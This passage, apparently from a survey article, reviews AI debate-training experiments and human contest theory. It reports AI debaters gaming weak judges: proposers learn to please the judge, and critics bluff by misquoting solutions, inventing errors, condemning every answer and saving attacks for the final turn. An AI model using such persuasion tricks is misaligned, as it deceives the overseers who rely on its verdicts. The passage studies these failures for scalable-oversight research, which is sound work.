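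Another experiment shows that an even match alone would not have helped. Instead of adding a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the preferred one with 1 and the other with 0. Exactly half the solutions win under this rule, so the outcome variance is always at its maximum. In this preliminary run, the proposer exploited the judge even faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The comparison made training more efficient, but it trained the proposer to please the judge. Allowing draws in the debate game also performed the same as or worse than having no critic.

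Learning to persuade a judge may also be easier than learning mathematics. Kenton and colleagues compared rewards on training problems with rewards on held-out problems. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the answer key, and training on only a fifth of the problems strengthened this contrast. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on every question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, every problem in a batch pushes the model towards the same persuasive habits, while the pushes towards better mathematics are more scattered. Even a small proportion of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could then affect how the model answers all the others.

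### Who is still learning

As in other self-play, the win rate between the current proposer and critic doesn't show whether training is working. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a proposer from one point in training debates critics from slightly earlier and later points.

The table illustrates the idea with invented win rates for the proposer, at a stage when both sides are improving.

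| | Critic from 20% of the way through | Critic from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer from 20% of the way through | 50% | 44% |
| Proposer from 25% | 56% | 50% |

Both sides improve during training, even though each still wins half its debates against an opponent from the same stage. The later proposer wins more often than the earlier one against the same critic, and the later critic wins more often than the earlier one against the same proposer. If both had stopped learning, the win rate would be about 50% in all four pairings.

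In a run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues matched each proposer with critics from up to 5% of training earlier or later. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither made consistent progress after that. Accuracy on the held-out problems levelled off at about the same time as the proposer's win rates, which makes it more likely that the earlier gains in win rate came from better mathematics.

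Cross-play measures improvement at winning verdicts, so by itself it can't distinguish better answers from better exploitation of the judge. A program that cycles through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, keeps beating its recent opponents, so it would appear to improve constantly in matches between nearby versions. The flat results therefore argue against fast cycles, but such short-range comparisons could miss a slow cycle or forgetting. For AlphaStar, forgetting was measured by playing each agent against all its past versions.

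To find out why the critic stops improving so early, Kenton and colleagues froze a set of solutions and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the model can often tell whether a solution is right but struggles to get the judge to agree.

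Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. Either would weaken the learning signal, because good and bad critiques would earn similar rewards. Persuasion is even harder because only the final answer counts, so showing that a step is faulty doesn't settle the verdict. The judge may have to work out the correct answer itself, which is difficult for a weak judge.

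### A weaker judge and a right of reply

A judge that can solve the problems itself has less need for a debate, so Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. They compared three versions of the game: a solution alone, a solution and a critique, and a solution, a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer. The rebuttal also had a word limit and earned the same reward as the solution.

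The judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with a critique and a rebuttal, less accurate with only a critique, and least accurate with neither, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. The proposer was nearly as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's verdicts still matched the truth less well, but they got worse at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how quickly the verdicts get worse may matter more for keeping the proposer accurate than how good they are at the start, although a worse judge does slow learning.

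Without a rebuttal, the critic easily swayed the weakened judge, mainly with bluffs such as misquoting the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. A rebuttal lets the proposer point out the bluff, which removes part of the critic's advantage from answering second. In one sample debate, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative without naming any error. The proposer replied that its calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in its favour. The proposer's rebuttals also became more aggressive during training, with capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn didn't make the debate more honest in tone.

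The rebuttal both provides the extra information and lets the proposer speak last, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. With the normal judge, preliminary runs found no benefit from a rebuttal, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found none in tests without training. This is less of a contradiction than it may seem, because before training the critic has not yet learned to bluff, so the proposer has less to rebut.

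Instructing debaters to be dishonest doesn't necessarily lower the proposer's peak accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. With the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to mislead. At first this critic was vague and often missed obvious mistakes. Later in training it frequently invented errors and the judge believed it, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates without these instructions.

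### Learning from a judge that rejects almost everything

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and saw the critic gain an advantage in a different way. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder problems from the MATH benchmark. In the shorter version, the proposer offered a solution and the critic argued against it. The longer version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

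The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer version, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and save its attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, it ended higher than in training without a critic and lower than in training on the true answers. The proposer can improve while usually losing because it learns from the difference between how correct and wrong answers fare, not from how often it wins. The table uses invented numbers, assumes half the proposer's answers are correct, and gives each answer a single vote.

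| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Correlation of verdicts with the truth | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the critic wins 94% of debates. The average reward is 0.06, so a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04 and a wrong one has −0.04. The update still favours correct answers, presumably because even an unfair critic is more convincing when there is a real error to point out. Acceptances are rare but slightly more reliable than in the first row, where the judge is good, because a correct answer is five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, compared with four times in the first row. But rejections carry almost no information, because 48% of the rejected answers are correct.

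The signal is therefore right on average but weak. The number of attempts needed to detect it grows with 1 over the square of the correlation, so it is about 13 times as high as in the first row. If the trainer compares eight attempts at a problem, the judge rejects all eight 61% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Averaging eight votes on each debate, as Kenton and colleagues do, would cut the number of attempts by a factor of almost seven if the votes were independent. They probably aren't, so the reduction would be smaller.

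The third row describes a critic that wins equally often against correct and wrong answers. The proposer can't learn anything from these results, and its rare wins only add noise. The early DeepMind runs without a word limit may have ended in something like this state, although Kenton and colleagues don't report the critic's separate win rates against correct and wrong answers, which would confirm it. The Qwen experiment limited each piece of text to 768 tokens, and this loose limit may have kept some difference between those two rates.

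A trainer without an answer key could easily misread both kinds of failure. If the proposer exploits the judge, its reward rises while its accuracy falls, and if the critic exploits the judge, the proposer's reward can fall while its accuracy rises.

The Qwen results are early evidence and come from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the differences between methods. The team also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it worse at the task. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from learning to reason within a tight limit, not from learning new mathematics. When the team used the Qwen model itself as the judge, its verdicts were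 almost perfect at the start and the training methods gave similar results. In that run too, the judge rejected correct answers more often over time, but the increase was slower and smaller.

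## How strong a critic has to be: tests on code, logic and proof problems

In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, training the critic along with the proposer took up about half of every training batch and produced a critic that exploited the judge unless its word count was limited. A trainer could instead update only the proposer. Whether that is enough depends on how much training improves a critic and how much stronger the critic is than the judge to begin with. Several 2026 experiments bear on these points, most without training any model.

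### Sampling as a stand-in for training

Sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge likes best can imitate the effect of training on the judge's verdicts. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how to supervise capable AI systems, applied this *best-of-n* method to both sides of a debate. If a pool holds N answers and one draws n of them at random, with replacement, the chance of keeping the answer ranked r-th from the bottom is

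(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw scores higher than this answer, and the second is the chance that every draw scores lower. Raising n puts more weight on the top answers, much as longer training would. Critiques follow the same formula with the ranking reversed, because lower judge scores are better for the critic.

A small tree with invented scores shows how the two sides interact. The proposer writes three answers, and the critic writes three critiques of each. Each score is the judge's probability that the answer is correct.

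| Answer | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average over critiques | Best-of-three critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| B (wrong but persuasive) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With three items and n = 3, the formula gives the top item a 70% chance, the middle one 26% and the bottom one 4%. The last column weights the critiques by these probabilities, so A's value is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63.

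When the proposer also uses best-of-three but faces no critic, it mostly keeps B, so only 26% of its chosen answers are correct, below the 33% it would get by picking at random. A critic that picks its critiques at random moves A to the top and raises accuracy to 70%. The best-of-three critic lowers every score, and the proposer's average win rate drops from 63% to 53%, but accuracy stays at 70% because the order of the answers doesn't change.

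A stronger critic matters only when it changes the ranking, and the change can be for the worse. If the third critique of A invents an error that the judge believes, lowering the score from 0.60 to 0.10, A's average is still 0.53, just ahead of B. Against the best-of-three critic, however, A's value falls to 0.28, below B's 0.30, and accuracy drops back to 26%.

### A critic helped, a stronger critic did not

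Arcadia Alignment used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters. For each question, the model wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question, which explains why there were only 28 questions. The questions were programming competition problems, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team chose questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered "yes" or "no". The score was the probability it assigned to "yes".

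Without a critic, selecting harder against the judge raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the same selection made the proposer win more often, but fewer of its answers were correct, which is judge exploitation. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. The critic also helped on the proofs.

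Strengthening the critic to best-of-10 then made essentially no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any domain, and neither did strengthening the rebuttals. Having a rebuttal at all raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions.

Debate also gives the judge more text, so the team tested whether the proposer could do as well by thinking longer. It gave the proposer as many extra tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

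Results varied by question, and a stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems. The team attributes this to critiques that included a numerical counterexample. In one problem, a program had to give the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it fitted the sample case. A weak critic tried two arms of length 1, calculated 6 steps, and noted that the formula also gives 6. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critic calculated 4 steps for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero.

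The right answer for that case is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first tip and, on average, four more to reach the other. Both critiques got the sum wrong, and the second reached the right verdict only because its wrong sum happened to differ from the formula's value. Selecting the strongest critiques therefore favours confident but false counterexamples as well as true ones, and a judge that answers in one word has little chance of telling them apart. On another problem, no critique found a working counterexample, and strengthening the critic made the proposer less accurate.

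### What the null result can and cannot rule out

The team gives three reasons why a small benefit from a stronger critic would be hard to detect. First, when the proposer chooses among few answers, even perfect criticism can't help it much. If 30% of its answers are correct, a flawless judge choosing between two of them would pick a correct one only 51% of the time. Second, a slightly stronger critic hardly changes how the answers rank. Third, a much stronger critic makes the estimates noisy because they then depend on a few critiques. With best-of-10 from a pool of 50, the five most damaging critiques carry 65% of the weight.

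On the programming problems with a rebuttal, strengthening the critic seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also strong, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish this. Arcadia Alignment therefore does not conclude that critic training is useless, and suggests that it might help on harder questions or once the proposer has learned to exploit an unchanging critic.

The debaters also worked without hidden reasoning, to save money. A critic that has to reason in public often lists several supposed flaws and withdraws them before it finds a real one, and by then the judge has reason to distrust it. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little on the programming problems, except that the proposer did better when there was no critic.

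Extra critiques can help by letting the judge's score be averaged over many ordinary critiques, which makes it less noisy, or by making it possible to pick the most damaging one. A follow-up analysis in the study's discussion found a large effect from averaging and a minimal one from picking the most damaging critique, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The "ordinary critic" in the main results already benefited from averaging over 50 critiques. In the invented tree, a single random critique of each answer would put B ahead of A in two of nine cases and tie them in one, whereas the averages always put A ahead.

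### Frozen critics in actual training

Kenton and colleagues report contrary evidence from a preliminary trial in their paper on mathematics debates. They trained a proposer against frozen critics, which they queried as a service, and it did no better than a proposer trained without a critic, or did worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. They describe the trial in a single sentence without figures, so the size of the difference and the number of runs are unknown, and "essential" is a strong word for this evidence.

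There is still a good argument for their conclusion. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one fixed judge that writes a critique before it votes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A critic that keeps learning can respond when the proposer finds a new trick. In the language-model games, too, a model learned less from two fixed opponents than from a copy of itself.

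The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because they involve very different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-n can make any answer or critique at most n times as likely as before. A trick that Sonnet would use once in 100,000 answers would appear at most once in 5,000 at best-of-20, the highest setting for the proposer. Reinforcement learning over thousands of updates has no such limit, and a trick that works on one question can spread to all the others. The Arcadia Alignment team says its method can't study this spread between questions, and it treats success in its test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It argues that the optimisation pressure was still not trivial, because the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points and judge exploitation appeared in some settings.

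The critics also supplied different amounts of information. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each of the proposer's answers got only one critique, and averaging the judge's eight votes doesn't remove the noise from whether that critique happened to be good or bad. This noise could explain some of the frozen critics' shortfall, and sampling several critiques per answer would reduce it without training the critic. The tasks and models differed too, and Kenton and colleagues' players could reason in private.

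Most plausibly, an untrained critic is enough while the proposer is still choosing among answers it would have written anyway, but stops being enough once the proposer has had time to adapt to it. The evidence for the second claim is thin. A direct test would train the same proposer on the same problems against a frozen critic and against a learning one, run each setup several times, and continue training well past the point where accuracy peaks.

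### When the critic knows no more than the judge

A critic has to start with something to tell the judge, whether or not it learns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how much a critic improves a judge's verdicts when none of the models are trained. They used 976 competition programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the set that Arcadia Alignment used. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the critics in the mathematics debates, this critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

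They scored the judge by macro-F1. For verdicts of "correct", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that are right and the share of correct answers that receive one. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "incorrect". It penalises a judge that approves everything. If 74% of the answers are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

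In the table, one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The critic's lead is its score at classifying answers minus the judge's score when it sees only the answer, calculated from the error rates the paper reports for each. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solves the tasks alone (debater, judge) | Critic's lead | Gain from debate | Judge checks for itself (consultancy → debate) |
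|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +19 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +16 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +12 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | −6 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | +1 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain this difference, because the debater solves 9 points more of the problems than the judge in both the first and fourth pairings, yet debate added 14 points in the first and almost nothing in the fourth. The critic's lead at classifying answers was larger in the three pairings where debate helped than in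 the other two. Among those three, though, a larger lead did not bring a larger gain, so the lead may only need to pass a threshold.

The judge also behaved differently in the last two pairings, doing less of its own checking once a critic had spoken. In one example, a gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program gives the wrong output when its input is zero. The judge replied with a table showing the program handling zero as a special case, which the code doesn't do, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Claude Opus, a language model, classified this behaviour from samples of transcripts, and no person checked its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the fall in checking from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

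Most of the gain came from catching wrong answers. In the first three pairings, debate cut the share of all cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share in which it rejected a correct one about the same. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it reinforces bad reasoning. For the first Qwen pairing, the published error rates imply that the judge approved about 95% of correct answers in both conditions, but 61% of wrong ones in consultancy and 33% in debate. J, the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, therefore rose from about 0.34 in consultancy to 0.62 in debate. For gpt-oss it hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.53.

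### Improving the judge instead

Elasky and colleagues then gave the same Qwen debates to a stronger judge, the 122-billion-parameter model that had also played the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also improved its verdicts in consultancy and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

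Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 across all four combinations of judge and instructions, close to the critic's own score. The judge seems to adopt the critic's assessment, so it can't be much more accurate than the critic. Debate therefore helps more when the judge would have missed more alone. On the code problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer did not close the gap to debate, and it made the weakest judge's verdicts worse.

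As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's lead and the judge's checking failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic that could classify solutions but struggled to convince the judge, which suggests that the critic's lead is not enough by itself.

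The study also does not test how training would change the critic. A critic that may agree with the proposer and gets no reward for winning has no reason to invent errors. Even so, on the code problems the untrained critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all cases, typically after tracing the program incorrectly. Rewarding a critic for every successful objection would probably make this more common. Elasky and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring the critic's lead and the judge's checking before relying on debate, but these measurements describe the start of training and would need repeating as the critic changes.

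### Judges who cannot check the claims

A judge can trace a program by hand or compare two grids, but a claim about the world is harder to check without looking it up. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study, tested debate on such claims. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, so they were evenly matched in every debate. Each debater defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

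The judges were eight language models and a total of 507 people recruited online for the experiments. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the people started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table gives the main results for people and for the models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
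| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Two other small open models also became less accurate, but not significantly. With consultancy, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

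The contrast in the title needs some care, because people began below the 50% that guessing would give and so had much more to gain. After the debate they were still less accurate than any of the five commercial models had been before it. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, who would get 57.6% or more right about 9% of the time by tossing coins. The study shows that debate moved people away from mistaken beliefs, but gives weaker evidence that it made them reliable.

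For the models, the results roughly fit the two conditions from the code and puzzle experiments. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to add. Gemma had the most to learn, but it probably couldn't tell true claims from invented ones, and its verdicts ended up no better than chance. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not measure whether judges checked claims. Differences between the commercial models also show that a judge's general ability is a poor guide to whether debate will help it. When the researchers told models to start from a mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% correct to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

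When a debater is equally likely to defend the true or the false statement, J is twice the judge's accuracy minus one. Gemma's J after a debate would be −0.05, so training debaters with Gemma as the judge would work about as well as tossing a coin, or push them very slightly towards falsehoods.

Using several judges helped people more than it helped models. Voting after the debate, weighted by confidence, raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. No form of voting significantly improved the accuracy of language models, even with seven judges. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models, some instructed to hold mistaken beliefs, raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Under the same conditions, the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, and copies with a correct minority view gave it up more often than copies with a mistaken one.

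## How people respond to stronger and weaker rivals, and what does not apply to machines

Psychologists and economists have built theories on the common belief that people try hardest when a contest is close. These theories depend on pride and the burden of effort, and neither appears in the rule that updates a program. The belief still makes the advice to train a program against its equals easy to accept. Two of the best-known theories can also produce the expression p(1 − p), which is the outcome variance of a win-or-lose game. The evidence about people is more mixed than the belief suggests.

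### Pride, flow and help from others

The psychologist Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, calculated the strength of a person's motivation by multiplying three quantities. The motive is how much the person cares about succeeding in general, the expectancy P is how likely success seems, and the incentive is how attractive success would be. Atkinson assumed that people take more pride in harder tasks and set the incentive at 1 − P, so that

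motivation to succeed = motive × P × (1 − P)

With a motive of 1, a task with a 90% chance of success scores 0.09 because success brings little pride, and a task with a 10% chance scores the same because there is little hope of success. An even chance scores the most, 0.25.

Fear of failure follows the same curve. Failing at an easy task is the most embarrassing, so Atkinson gave failure an incentive of −P, and the chance of failing is 1 − P. People whose fear outweighs their wish to succeed therefore dislike an even chance most. If they can choose, they should pick a very easy task or one so hard that failing isn't embarrassing. But if they are assigned a task, they can avoid failure only by succeeding, so Atkinson expected fearful people to try hardest at 50% too.

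He tested the prediction about effort by offering female students a small cash prize for good work on two 20-minute tasks. He varied their chances of winning by telling them how many people they were competing with and how many prizes there were. Students with a strong achievement motive and those with a weak one both performed better when their chances were intermediate than when they were very high or very low.

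The prediction about choice has been less accurate. Petrovsky (2022), in *Risk-Taking as Designed by Lefebvre*, reports that people who care more about success than failure preferred tasks with a 30% to 40% chance of success, and that results for fearful people were ambiguous. On Atkinson's curve, motivation at 35% is still 91% of its peak, so the error is small, but it is always toward harder tasks. Petrovsky proposes a model with a preferred chance of 38%, but he fits it to known results and doesn't test it on new ones.

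Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described a different benefit of a good match in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), which drew on interviews with rock climbers, chess players, surgeons and dancers. He used the word *flow* for complete, enjoyable absorption in an activity, which tends to occur when the challenge matches the person's skill. Too much challenge causes anxiety and too little causes boredom. The theory explains why people keep playing close games, which matters for learning because a bored or anxious person may stop practising. It doesn't explain how much they learn from each game.

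In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described the *zone of proximal development*, the gap between the problems a child can solve alone and those the child can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable classmate. In his example, two children do equally well alone, but with help one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. The idea gives little support to even matches, since the helper is stronger than the child and the most useful tasks are ones the child can't yet do alone.

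### The cost of effort in a tournament

Economists reach the even match by a route that needs no pride. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied workers who compete for a fixed prize, such as a promotion. Each worker's output is the skill they have chosen to build up, μ, plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets W₁ and the other gets W₂. Lazear and Rosen had in mind investments that people make early in their careers, but economists apply the same argument to effort in a single contest. Each worker keeps adding effort until

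(W₁ − W₂) × g(μⱼ − μₖ) = C′(μⱼ)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. The left-hand side is the prize gap times g, the amount by which a little more effort raises the chance of winning. A little more effort changes the result only when the two workers are almost level, so g depends on how likely luck is to leave them that way. The value of g is usually highest when the workers are equally good.

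If luck follows the S-shaped curve behind Elo ratings, g equals p(1 − p). Suppose also that the cost of effort grows with its square and that one worker has a fixed head start in ability. Both workers then choose the same effort, proportional to p(1 − p). When the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, each tries 36% as hard as two equals would, and at 99% only 4% as hard. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. The weaker worker eases off because extra effort would almost certainly be wasted, and the stronger one does so because they would probably win anyway.

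Lazear and Rosen describe two ways an employer can raise effort in an uneven contest. The employer can widen the prize gap, which at a 99% win rate would have to be about 25 times as large to restore the effort of an even match, or give the weaker worker a handicap. In a competitive market, they calculate, the handicap would cover only half of the skill gap, so the stronger worker would keep an advantage.

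In this model, if employers can't tell how able workers are, weaker workers want to join the firms where the strongest compete, because the prizes there are better. Firms then have to use credentials or past performance to keep the contests even.

### Contested evidence

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the discouragement effect has no robust basis in the theory of single-stage contests. Among the commonly used models, they find only one, apart from mathematically equivalent versions, in which both sides reduce their effort when they are unequally matched. In other models, inequality between rivals can raise total effort, or its effect depends on how one defines inequality.

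In one example, a stronger player's effort counts for more and the rival's for less. If t is the ratio of the stronger player's strength to the weaker player's, the stronger player exerts an effort of t and the weaker one 1/t. The total, t + 1/t, is lowest when the players are equal and rises only slightly as they become unequal, from 2 to 2.01 at t = 1.1. At t = 1.1, the weaker player's effort already exceeds their expected winnings, so these numbers hold only if the weaker player has to compete.

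In contests with more than two players, effort also depends on how the prizes are divided. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, show that stronger players try harder than weaker ones if only the winner gets a prize. If everyone except the last gets the same prize, weaker players try harder because they are most likely to come last.

The best-known field evidence is from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then by far the most successful player. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained it.

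Comparing golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods needs careful controls, because Woods chose which tournaments to enter. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, found that highly ranked players took 6.0 more strokes on average in the tournaments he entered. After controls for course, weather, prize money and strength of the field, the difference was about 1.1 strokes.

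Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis as closely as they could. For highly ranked players, they estimated an effect of 0.87 strokes in the first round, compared with Brown's 0.60. It fell to 0.68 when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. When they also allowed for the chance that shared conditions, such as where the holes are, might affect everyone's scores in a tournament, the estimates became less certain, and 0.68 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Over a whole tournament, their closest replication gave an effect of 1.2 strokes, with a margin of error of about two strokes either way, which is compatible with both no effect and Brown's estimate of 1.4.

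They conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect. That fits their results for whole tournaments, but their first-round results for men's golf still lean towards Brown's. Annika Sörenstam dominated women's golf in the same years, and her presence made no reliable difference to highly ranked rivals. The skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn did not reliably change their highly ranked rivals' times either.

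The lowest-ranked men were about eight percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier competed. Babington and colleagues suggest this may be because downhill skiers have several practice runs, in which weaker skiers can study the lines that better ones take. Taking safer lines could also have helped them finish.

Darts is a cleaner test because players take turns and don't interfere with each other's throws. Brox and Goller (2024, *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*) studied 4,776 professional matches, using the random element in the draw to separate the opponent's effect from other influences. The weaker player performed worse as the skill gap widened, even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player did moderately better, whereas the tournament argument predicts that both would ease off.

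Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, or may try harder because they would regret losing to a much weaker opponent. Starting first, which is an advantage in darts, helped weaker players and did not harm stronger ones. The results support a discouragement effect only among weaker players, and these professionals' worse throws may reflect nerves more than a decision to save effort.

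### A gain with no cost to set against it

A program that trains only on wins and losses has no counterpart for most of these mechanisms.

| What affects people | Counterpart in a program that learns only from results |
|---|---|
| Effort has a cost, so people save it when it won't change the result | None, because the update includes no charge for effort |
| Beating a stronger rival brings more pride | None, unless the trainer gives a larger reward for it |
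| Fear of failing leads people to very easy or very hard tasks | None, because the trainer picks the opponents |
| Boredom or anxiety makes people stop practising | None, because the trainer sets the number of games |
| A larger prize can restore effort | A larger reward magnifies the signal and the noise equally |
| People learn by watching and with help | Possible only if the method uses more than the result |

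The tournament condition balances the gain from effort against its cost. A policy-gradient update has a gain that also shrinks with p(1 − p), but nothing that corresponds to the cost. In both cases, a 99% win rate shrinks the gain by a factor of about 25. Lazear and Rosen's workers will still try as hard as equals would if the employer makes the prize gap 25 times as large. Making a program's rewards 25 times as large doesn't help in the same way, because the noise in the updates grows by the same factor. The program still needs about 25 times as many games as it would against an equal opponent. Algorithms that normalise the rewards, such as GRPO, cancel the increase entirely.

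A head start may encourage a weaker person. It can help a program by bringing its results closer to even, so that each game gives the program more information.

After a thousand straight losses, a person may get discouraged and give up the game. A program that keeps losing does not get discouraged, but it eventually stops changing. The trainer can then replace the opponent with a weaker one, and the program will learn from the new games as well as it would have before, so the losses waste only computing time.

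Some training failures look like discouragement, such as when the model's reasoning shrank in SPIRAL after Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines. Hopeless odds can't have been the cause, because the model was playing a recent copy of itself.

People can learn a lot from one lost game by replaying it, asking the winner to explain a move, or hearing from a coach where they went wrong. A program needs a training method that supplies this kind of information, such as the search that taught AlphaGo Zero which moves to prefer. Perhaps the closest counterpart to Vygotsky's helper is the method that gave maths models the opening steps of a worked solution when they couldn't solve a problem alone. In both cases, the learner gets help with a task that is too hard instead of being given an easier one.

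### Why the 85% rule gives a different number

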